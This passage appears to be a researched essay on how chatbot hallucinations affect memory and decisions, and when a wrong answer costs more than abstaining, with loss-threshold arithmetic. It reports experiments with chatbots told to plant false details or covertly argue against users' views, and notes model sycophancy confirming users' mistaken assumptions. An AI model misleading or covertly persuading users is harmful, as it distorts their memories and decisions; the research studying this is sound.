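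A week later, the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group was unchanged, but the number in the unquestioned group had almost doubled, so the ratio between the groups fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the other groups had begun to confuse the video with suggestions or with their own imagination. The first memory test may have contributed, because it also mentioned the false details. For example, one question was whether participants had seen a robber with a tattoo.

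The researchers also reported that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the unquestioned group, but that figure is hard to interpret. Each false memory scored from 1 to 3 for confidence, yet the unquestioned group averaged 0.475, so the average must have included zeros for people without false memories. The group with more false memories would therefore have had a higher average even if everyone who had false memories was equally confident in them.

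Some of the false answers may also not have been memories. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot that appeared to have access to the evidence. Some may have said yes when asked about the tattoo because they trusted the police, without picturing it. Unlike Loftus's 1978 study, the follow-up test didn't ask participants to separate what they had seen from what they had been told, in this case by the chatbot.

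An ordinary chatbot isn't given a list of falsehoods to confirm, so its effect would probably be weaker. But models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, and Chan and colleagues consider this a critical factor. If a user's question contains a mistaken assumption, the chatbot may confirm it in the same way without anyone having planned it.

### Summaries and conversations that mislead

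Some of the same researchers ran a second experiment closer to everyday use. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then assigned 36 of them to each of five conditions. One group read an honest summary by GPT-4o, and another read a summary that mixed false points with true ones. Two more groups discussed the article with an honest or a misleading version of the chatbot, and the last group had no summary or discussion. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten genuine and five false, had appeared in the article.

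People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest genuine ones. Hedrih (2026) reports that in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, they were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest conditions. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the difference from the honest and control groups was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a small effect.

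In the robbery experiment, by contrast, confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups, possibly because the police chatbot confirmed participants' correct answers as well as the planted errors. When a chatbot contradicts what someone correctly remembers, the person may both accept the false point and start to doubt their true memories.

This experiment has a better comparison than the first because the honest and misleading chatbots did the same job. However, participants were tested immediately, had no personal interest in the articles, and had no other source to consult. In MIT Media Lab's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Pataranutaporn warns that a model's hallucination "continues, and can make us hallucinate as well". The experiments support this for chatbots that researchers told to mislead. Spontaneous hallucinations are scattered across topics and usually appear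 among true statements, so they could affect memory less.

### False claims in people's reasons

A falsehood can affect a person's decision even if they never pass it on. In *When Hallucinations Travel* (2026), two groups of 295 and 242 people chose between medications after reviewing standardised information and receiving an AI reply that contained milder or more severe hallucinations.

In the first study, the more severe hallucinations changed how people understood one of the risks and how much weight they gave to a drug's onset and duration. They also made people more likely to confuse the AI's claims with the original information. The confusion was greatest when the AI invented an explanation of how something worked. This fits the warehouse experiment, where the false detail people kept using was also an explanation.

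The second study examined what people said as they talked through their decisions. After more severe hallucinations, they included more of the false content in their reasons, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original evidence. When they later recalled the interaction, they were worse at reasoning about where the claims had come from. The effects on what they passed on afterwards were more limited.

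Participants in both studies had received accurate information before the AI replied, so the hallucinations influenced them despite competing evidence. The limited transmission is reassuring about rumours but less so about decisions, because forgetting an invented mechanism a week later doesn't help someone who picked the wrong drug because of it.

### Confident sources and beliefs that harden

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Celeste Kidd, a psychologist, and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, argued that false beliefs people get from AI models would be unusually hard to undo.

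1. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, a habit that begins in early childhood. Human speakers show doubt by hesitating, correcting themselves or saying "I think", whereas a model produces the same fluent prose whether or not it is right.
2. Repetition strengthens belief in false statements, even those that contradict what a person already knows. As companies build models into search engines and phones, people will meet the models' fabrications more often.
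3. People ask questions when they are uncertain, which is also when they are most open to changing their minds. An answer removes the uncertainty whether or not it is correct. Their curiosity then drops, and they give less weight to any evidence that comes later.

Kidd and Birhane add that one system can give its many users the same false belief, which can spread further through conversation. Model output also enters the training data of later models, which may then repeat the error.

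The third step is the most distinctive because it concerns people who have no memory of their own to distort. Some later evidence fits it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Participants sent only four or five messages on average, and the chatbot could convince people that the theory was true. But those beliefs were new, and the experiment doesn't show that they were harder to change than beliefs from any other source.

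Some evidence also suggests that people treat chatbots as knowledgeable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an adviser that argued for one of two answers. People relied on the adviser 83% of the time when it was an AI and 65% when it was another person. Their reliance on AI tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence that it was inaccurate.

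Kidd and Birhane's article is an argument from general psychology, not an experiment, and they called for studies to measure the effects they predicted. Their premise that generative models could neither represent uncertainty nor communicate its absence is also out of date. Researchers have since found internal signals of uncertainty in several models, and some current models often decline to answer. The concern still applies to the answers models do give.

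Their conclusion that false beliefs are "not easily correctable" is the part most open to dispute.

### Whether warnings and corrections help

Warnings reduce the misinformation effect even when they come after the false information, according to *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*. They are less effective against claims people have already used in their reasoning. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2010 that explicitly warning people that corrected claims can continue to influence them reduced that influence but did not eliminate it.

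General warnings about AI have worked less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce how much a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning. A notice under the chat window that the model can make mistakes is this kind of warning, and may work no better. Labels that identify the author don't seem to help either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels.

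Immediate feedback on particular answers has a much larger effect. Jones and colleagues had participants talk to an AI that was either right or wrong in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the AI argued for an answer that could be right or wrong. If participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that the researchers did not treat as meaningful. In this study, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they were told its answers were wrong, and chatbot users usually are not told.

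Firmly held beliefs can also change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 33rd percentile of belief. If one conversation can shift long-standing beliefs that far, a chatbot's false answer is unlikely to become permanent as soon as someone accepts it.

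The size of this effect is uncertain. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that some of it comes from how researchers measured belief. In the original version of these experiments, participants explained their theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief in an AI's restatement of what they had written. Some may never have fully endorsed the restatement.

Correcting one false claim also doesn't prepare people to recognize the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in the misinformation discussed but built no lasting ability to tell true from false. Someone would therefore have to notice and correct each hallucination separately.

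### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments showed a falsehood directly to people who were paid to pay attention. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other standard features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

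Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift is small enough to be chance, but the effect of covert argument on the three questions combined was just large enough to be statistically significant.

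This is partly because the covert chatbot seldom made the argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the argument. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

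The influence may also have faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. Velez and colleagues caution against treating these as causal estimates, because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about.

These results suggest that laboratory effects may be weaker in everyday use. In the robbery experiment, participants encountered five false details in a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes, far more than most users would encounter about a single event. However, basic income is a matter of opinion, so people can weigh arguments about it against their own values. Someone who asks for a court date or a drug dose may have nothing to compare the answer with.

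The covert chatbot also had to slip its argument into conversations about something else, whereas a hallucination usually appears in the answer to the user's own question. This difference could matter. In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to present the topic either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

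## Is a false answer worse than no answer?

A false answer can distort memory and belief, but it doesn't follow that it does more harm than no answer. Adam Kalai, who helped to prove the theorems on why models guess, raised the question in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes on that lecture, ask why hallucinations are particularly concerning. They reply that false information can have greater consequences than "I don't know", and mention court cases that models invented. They don't argue for this conclusion, but one can build an argument for it from four premises:

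1. The reader cannot tell the false answer from a true one.
2. The reader will therefore believe it or act on it.
3. A false belief costs more than ignorance, because people who think they have the answer stop looking for it.
4. Silence leaves the reader no worse off than before they asked.

If all four premises are true, a false answer is worse than no answer. In 2023, Kidd and Birhane put forward the idea that an answer ends the search. Each premise fails for some questions, so the argument supports at most the claim that no answer is generally better than a false one.

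### Answers that are easy to test

Some falsehoods are so absurd that they fool almost nobody. Google's AI Overview once displayed a claim from the satirical website The Onion that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. Joe Slater, in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, thinks such obvious falsehoods are unlikely to deceive people, and worries more that chatbots will entrench common false beliefs. But hallucinations are plausible by definition, so absurd answers don't count against the argument.

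A better objection is that a plausible answer can still be quick to test. Code either runs or fails, and anyone can check the solution to an equation by substituting it. Someone trying to remember a film's title may recognise it when they see it. In these cases, the reader can test the answer instead of judging it by how it reads, and a wrong one wastes only the time it takes to try it.

A user can check an answer about a stranger's birthday or the ruling in an old court case only by looking it up, which is the work they wanted to avoid. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who couldn't look anything up accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

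### Answers that people ignore or can still use

People don't adopt everything a chatbot suggests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had 1,298 UK adults assess medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct. If everything they listed came from the chatbot, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than choosing at random.

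A false suggestion does little harm if nobody adopts it, which counts against the second premise. People also ignored many of the right suggestions, which makes answering less valuable.

Other false answers are close enough to help. An engineer who needs the heating value of coke for a rough fuel estimate loses nothing if the chatbot gives 25 million Btu per short ton instead of 24.8. In their lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues point out that the harm from an error depends on how someone uses the answer. A wrong birthday may have no consequences, but it could be harmful in a hospital where staff need the date to verify a patient's treatment.

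### Seeking truth and avoiding error

Long before chatbots, philosophers debated whether a false belief is worse than none. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old emigrant ship is unsafe. Instead of paying for an overhaul, he stifles his doubts until he sincerely believes the ship is sound, and he collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was sound on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

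Part of Clifford's reasoning supports the claim that false beliefs end the search for truth. He argues that a person who already holds a belief cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. He also warns that people who believe things too easily will lose "the habit of testing things".

Clifford's warning about credulity applies equally to true answers, since someone who accepts twenty correct answers without any reason to trust them is as credulous as someone who accepts twenty false ones. His rule therefore supports checking answers more than withholding them. It doesn't require people to check everything, because a chatbot's good record on a subject is itself evidence.

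The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), objected that knowing the truth and avoiding error are "two separable laws". A person can avoid every error by believing nothing, but will also miss every truth. Similarly, a chatbot that always replies "I don't know" gives its users no false answers, but no correct ones either. James thought that people who put avoiding error first were expressing a fear of being fooled, and that the evidence doesn't oblige anyone to share that fear. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

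If James is right, there is no fixed way to weigh truths gained against errors avoided. AA-Omniscience weights the two equally, but a lawyer and a quiz player could each reasonably prefer a different weighting.

James's position is more moderate than the comparison with the general suggests. His essay defends religious faith, and its main claim covers only momentous choices that the evidence can't settle and that a person can't avoid making. When people can wait for evidence, he advises them to wait. He concedes that people seldom need to act so urgently that a false belief would serve them better than no belief. James therefore mostly agrees with Clifford that a false belief is worse than ignorance, but they disagree about how much risk of error to accept for a chance at the truth.

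The exceptions are choices that can't wait. If someone with sudden chest pain does nothing because they have no answer, the result is the same as if a chatbot had told them to stay at home. If the chatbot tells them they are having a heart attack when they actually have a blood clot in the lung, the false answer still gets them to hospital.

### Where people turn instead

The weakest premise is that getting no answer leaves the reader no worse off. This is nearly true at first, when the reader has lost only the time it took to ask. But they still have the question, and how much the lack of an answer hurts them depends on whether they then find a better source, find a worse one, or give up.

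The trial by Bean and colleagues is some of the best evidence on this because it included people with no assigned chatbot. It randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

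When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenario without a human user, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of doing so, which implies a share of up to about 48%, and they were also more likely to name the most serious conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and overall only 43% of choices were right.

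Much of the chatbots' knowledge did not make it into participants' answers. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the chats, depending on the model, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

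In this trial, people without a chatbot did at least as well as people with one, which supports the fourth premise. But the researchers compared having no chatbot with having one that gave a mixture of true and false answers, so the trial can't show how people would do with a chatbot that answered some questions and declined others.

The models also date from 2024, and current ones know more medicine. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help real users, who may still describe their symptoms badly. The scenarios involved common conditions, so many participants may have recognised the symptoms without help, and people in the UK can look up symptoms on the National Health Service website. Someone whose only alternative is an online forum or a confident but mistaken friend could lose more when a chatbot declines to answer.

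A missing answer can also do the most harm to people who have fewer other ways to find one. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test of seven AI products by the American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Someone who reads only Spanish may also find it harder to look up the answer, since only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

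Answering more of those questions wouldn't necessarily help, because the answers are worse in Spanish. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots the same voting questions in English and Spanish. They rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. They rated 12% of the English answers outdated or wrong, compared with 18% of the Spanish ones.

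### Better and worse ways to decline

A chatbot that doesn't answer a question can reduce the harm by telling people where to look. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that until early February 2026, Google's AI Overview answered the researchers' election questions with summaries averaging about 225 words, and 55.6% of these summaries mentioned the state's official election website. Google then began replacing some of the summaries with bare lists of links. The report counted none of these lists as mentioning the official site.

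The drop from 55.6% to zero exaggerates the loss. A list without text can't recommend a source, but in searches without a Google account, the lists still averaged 1.6 links to state government sites. They also contained more links overall, 9.6 compared with 3.7 before. Voters could still reach the official site but were no longer told which link to trust.

ChatGPT was more helpful on a question it couldn't answer. Without someone's address, it can't identify their closest polling station. When researchers asked this question, it mentioned the official state site in 88.2% of its replies, compared with 33.6% for other questions. Anthropic's Claude instead displays a banner directing people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Such a banner helps whether the chatbot answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines.

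An abstention can also mislead, depending on its wording. A lawyer who reads "I can find no record of that case" may conclude that the case doesn't exist, when the chatbot has no information about it. "I don't know" is less likely to create a false belief.

### Forgetting what nobody mentions

*Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Hirst and Koppel, 2007) reports three experiments on how silence affects memory, using word pairs, stories and free conversation. When a speaker recalled only part of what the speaker and a listener had both learned, both became more likely to forget related material that the speaker left out. This is a form of retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some memories makes related ones harder to recall.

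Suppose two colleagues attend a meeting where five decisions are made, and one later talks through three of them with the other. The listener may then find the remaining two harder to remember than details of a different meeting that nobody has discussed.

This forgetting comes from mentioning some memories while leaving out related ones, so it doesn't show that silence alone is harmful. *Toward a Science of Silence* (Stone, Coman and colleagues, 2012) classifies silences by whether the person privately recalls the memory, whether the silence is intentional, and whether the unspoken memory is related to what people do talk about. The third factor is the one that matters for a chatbot's reply. "I don't know" brings up no memories, so it shouldn't make related ones harder to reach. There is also no good evidence that memories fade just because nobody mentions them. In the Association for Psychological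 Science's *The Complex Relationship between Memory and Silence*, Charles Stone, the lead researcher, traces much of that belief to Freud.

The research therefore suggests that an answer can make people forget what it leaves out. If a chatbot summarises three of the meeting's five decisions, the reader may forget the other two, even if every statement in the summary is true. This is an extrapolation, because the listeners in these experiments heard other people, not chatbots. Stone, Barnier and colleagues later extended the research to conversations about people's own pasts, because they thought the effect had to occur with meaningful material before anyone could claim that it shapes memory. Stone argues elsewhere that the context of a conversation affects how much people forget. The effect can't occur when someone never knew the information, as with most questions people ask a chatbot.

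### A voter who needs a deadline

The argument that a false answer is worse than none works well for a voter who asks for the registration deadline. A wrong date looks just like a right one, and the voter has a clear reason to act on it.

Suppose the voter registration deadline is 5 October. If the chatbot gives 12 October, the voter may register too late and lose their vote. If it gives 28 September, someone who asks in early September will register early and lose nothing, but someone who asks on 1 October may give up with four days left. Without an answer, these voters would have had a reason to keep looking and could have found the correct date on the state's election website.

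In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots 15 ordinary voting questions about each of ten states. They found that 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and judged that these could mislead voters. Two answers from Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. The researchers asked each question only once and deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so 12% is not a national average.

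The test that Gardner describes found a similar rate, with 13.9% of answers about voting logistics outdated or wrong in October 2026. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When NPR reported the figures in November, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got comparable results on the web version.

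Only 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Since 13.9% of the answers were false, at least 8% were false but could not have misled a voter in these ways. Even on a subject with high stakes, most of the false answers in this test probably did no more harm than no answer would have done.

Other tests found very different error rates. States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from early 2026, although at least 79 were lists of links that made no claims. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests used different questions and definitions of an error, so we can't tell from these figures how often a typical voter would be misled.

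Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude have become more open to questions about the midterms. This will help voters who would otherwise never have looked up the deadline, since someone who gives up after "I don't know" can miss it just like someone with the wrong date. None of these tests measured how many voters give up. For a deadline, the safest reply is probably a link to the official page, with or without a date.

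### A programmer who needs a function name

When a programmer asks for the name of a function, a false answer is usually not much worse than none, because the mistake is easy to detect. If the function doesn't exist, the program stops with an error message when it reaches that line. The programmer has lost a minute and can ask again or check the documentation. The false name may even be close enough to the real one to help them find it.

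The programmer doesn't need to believe the answer before trying it. Clifford, despite his strict rule about belief, accepts that people must often act on probabilities, because acting and observing the results can provide the evidence they lack. Running a line of code in a safe test environment is an easy way to get that evidence.

But some wrong answers pass the test. If the function exists but handles dates or missing values differently from what the chatbot described, the code will run and produce wrong results, perhaps for months. An invented package name is riskier, because an attacker could publish malicious software under that name, and the programmer would then install it when first testing the answer. In both cases the argument applies again, because the reader can't easily tell that the answer is false.

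### A witness trying to remember a face

A false answer could do the most damage to a witness. If a chatbot has no information about a robber's face, any detail it supplies is a guess. The witness may still come to remember that detail, as with the tattoo in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues.

A voter given the wrong deadline can still look up the right one, but a witness may have no record of the face except memory. If a false detail changes that memory, a later correction may not restore the original. Giving the witness no answer would leave the memory unchanged, apart from ordinary forgetting.

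Even a true detail could harm a witness's memory. If the chatbot had access to another witness's statement and discussed only the robber's beard and glasses, research by Cuc and colleagues suggests that the witness might become less able to recall the nose or the scar. They didn't study faces, so this is uncertain. But if it holds, a chatbot that interviews witnesses should ask open questions and offer no details of its own, true or false.

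### Choosing before anyone knows

The four-premise argument compares silence with an answer already known to be false, but a chatbot has to choose whether to answer before anyone knows if its answer is false. Even if every false answer were worse than silence, it wouldn't follow that a chatbot should decline whenever it might be wrong, just as some bets are worth making even though losing a bet is always worse than not betting.

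The experiment in which GPT-5 abstained if its two answers disagreed shows the difference. It lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. If the argument is sound, users were better off without the wrong answers. But they also lost the right ones, and the four premises don't show how to weigh that loss against the benefit.

Clifford and James both recognised that people have to choose without knowing the outcome. Clifford judged the shipowner by the evidence he had when the ship sailed, whether or not it sank. By that standard, a chatbot's guess is no more justified when it happens to be right. James's general also has to decide before the battle, without knowing which soldiers will be wounded. James conceded that a false belief is seldom better than none, which is compatible with his view that the chance of finding the truth can be worth the risk of error.

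The trial by Bean and colleagues shows that the value of a right answer also depends on whether people could have found it elsewhere. If they would have found the same information anyway, a right answer only saves them time, which justifies little risk of a wrong one. The same answer could be worth much more to people with nowhere else to look.

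## When a guess is worth making

Whether a chatbot should risk an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. Count a right answer as a gain of 1 and silence as 0, and let L be the loss from a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its average value is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than silence, when:

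p > L / (1 + L)

L is the number of right answers needed to make up for a wrong one. If a programmer saves three minutes when a suggested function name works and loses one minute when it doesn't, L is 1/3.

| L | Example | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | A function name that is quick to test | 25% |
| 1 | A quiz that deducts a point for a wrong answer | 50% |
| 9 | A citation in a court filing, for a lawyer who would give up nine good ones to avoid a fake | 90% |

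The same arithmetic can show whether a remedy is worth using. Having GPT-5 abstain when its two answers disagreed removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. That is an improvement for anyone whose L is above 7/30, or about 0.23. Judging from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 10 right answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, which is an improvement only if L is above about 0.53. The programmer in the table should therefore want the check on GPT-5 but not on Gemini.

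### A rule from machines that read print

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters, which can be too worn or smudged to identify. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow assigned a penalty to each possible outcome in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. The machine could reject a character instead of naming it.

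In 1970, Chow published a simpler form of the rule, which Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, summarises. The machine rejects a pattern if every possible reading has a probability below 1 − t. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), t depends on three costs:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right)

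Here silence has a loss of 0, a right answer a loss of −1 (a gain of 1) and a wrong answer a loss of L. So t = 1 / (1 + L), and the machine should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, is at least 1 − t, or L / (1 + L). This rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and in practice the machine has only estimates.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for testing language models. They start from a confidence threshold t, which is different from Chow's t, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is L / (1 + L), then 1 − t is 1 / (1 + L), so the deduction equals L.

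They also use an equivalent scheme without negative scores, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If t is 0.75, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores of 1, −L and 0.

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, a question that includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. If errors aren't penalised, the model is instructed to make its best guess. Without such instructions, a model may abstain on a test that doesn't penalise errors or guess on one that does, and lose points either way. Students face the same choice in exams, but they usually know the marking scheme.

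Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on SimpleQA, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. Stating the penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. Comparing two answers had lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, but it improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A company that ranked its models by these scores would have had a reason to adopt the comparison.

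The models still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to everything.

### Two models that nearly tie

L can also determine which of two models is better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon, and 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 7.5 wrong answers (15% of the 50 it didn't get right) and Astra about 18.9 (51% of 37). These results come from the first version of AA-Omniscience and can't be combined with those from v1.1.

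The table shows each model's right answers minus L times its wrong ones, per 100 questions.

| L | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 6.4 |
| 9 | −17.5 | −106.8 |

At L = 1, the two models score almost the same. Artificial Analysis gives their net scores as 42 and 43, which differ slightly from the table because the published percentages are rounded. Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon but about 11.4 more wrong ones, so Argon scores higher once L exceeds 13 / 11.4, or about 1.14. The programmer should therefore choose Astra and the lawyer should choose Argon, which the nearly equal net scores don't show.

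The lawyer shouldn't act on every answer from either model, though. Argon was right on about 87% of its definite answers and Astra on about 77%, and the lawyer needs 90%. Acting on every answer is worse than acting on none when L is above about 6.7 for Argon and 3.3 for Astra. These accuracy rates are averages over difficult questions, but the rule applies to each answer separately. Some of Argon's answers probably had a much better than 87% chance of being right, but the lawyer would need a way to tell which.

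### Why free information should not hurt

The lawyer could ignore both models, and then their answers would do no harm. In 1967, I. J. Good proved more generally that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational person's decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The proof compares deciding now with deciding after learning something:

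1. For each thing the person might learn, they choose the option that is best in light of it.
2. One of the options is always whatever they would have chosen without the information, so in no case do they expect to do worse than that.
3. Averaging over everything they might learn therefore gives an expected value at least as high as that of deciding now. It is higher if some of the information would change their choice.

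Answers don't have to be reliable to be useful. Suppose readers know that a chatbot is right 80% of the time. A reader with an L of 9, who loses nine times as much from acting on a false answer as they gain from acting on a correct one, ignores the chatbot and is as well off as if it hadn't answered. A reader with an L of 3 acts on the same answers and gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per question on average, even though some of the answers are false.

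*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or other resources, and that the person updates their beliefs correctly and chooses by expected value. It also assumes that learning the information doesn't change how the options turn out. Hearing how a film ends is free, for example, but it can spoil the film.

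An answer that might be wrong is, on average, no worse than silence if readers judge the source's reliability correctly, can ignore the answer, and can read it without spending time or effort. The first two conditions are the important ones for chatbots. Some people can't ignore an answer, such as a witness who absorbs a suggested detail or someone who keeps relying on a claim after it has been corrected. Most other readers can ignore an answer they distrust, so for them the danger is trusting it too much.

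### What over-trust costs

Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but a reader believes it is right 95% of the time. Acting on a right answer gains the reader 1 point, and acting on a wrong one loses 9, so they need 90% confidence to act. They therefore act, expecting to gain an average of 0.5 points per question (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), but they actually lose an average of 1 point (0.8 − 0.2 × 9). They would have done better with no answers, or with the same answers and an accurate idea of the source's reliability, because at 80% confidence they would not have acted.

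The same mistake does less damage at other values of L.

| L | Confidence needed | What the reader does | Gain they expect | Gain they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Acts | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | Acts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | Acts | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 30 | 97% | Ignores the answer | 0 | 0 |

Over-trust makes an answer worse than silence only when the confidence needed to act on it lies between the source's true reliability and the reliability the reader assumes. In this example, that means L is between 4 and 19. The answers are worth acting on anyway if L is below 4, and even this reader won't act on them if it is above 19. The damage is greatest just below 19, where the reader expects almost no gain and loses nearly 3 per question.

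Trusting a source too little is safer than trusting it too much. A reader who thinks a 95% reliable source is right only half the time will ignore it when L is 9. That reader misses an average gain of 0.5 per question but does no worse than if the source had given no answer. But readers in the experiments often trusted false answers.

### Who decides what a wrong answer costs

The programmer and the lawyer may use the same chatbot. If it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, the lawyer gets answers that are too risky to use. Raising the threshold to 90% withholds many suggestions that were worth trying from the programmer.

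Users could state their own L, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold in real prompts. The developer then has to choose for them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. Any L above zero fits that ranking, so a model could follow it whether it answers at 5% confidence or waits for 99%. Developers also have a commercial reason to set L low, because they lose customers who tire of abstentions but seldom bear the losses from customers' mistakes.

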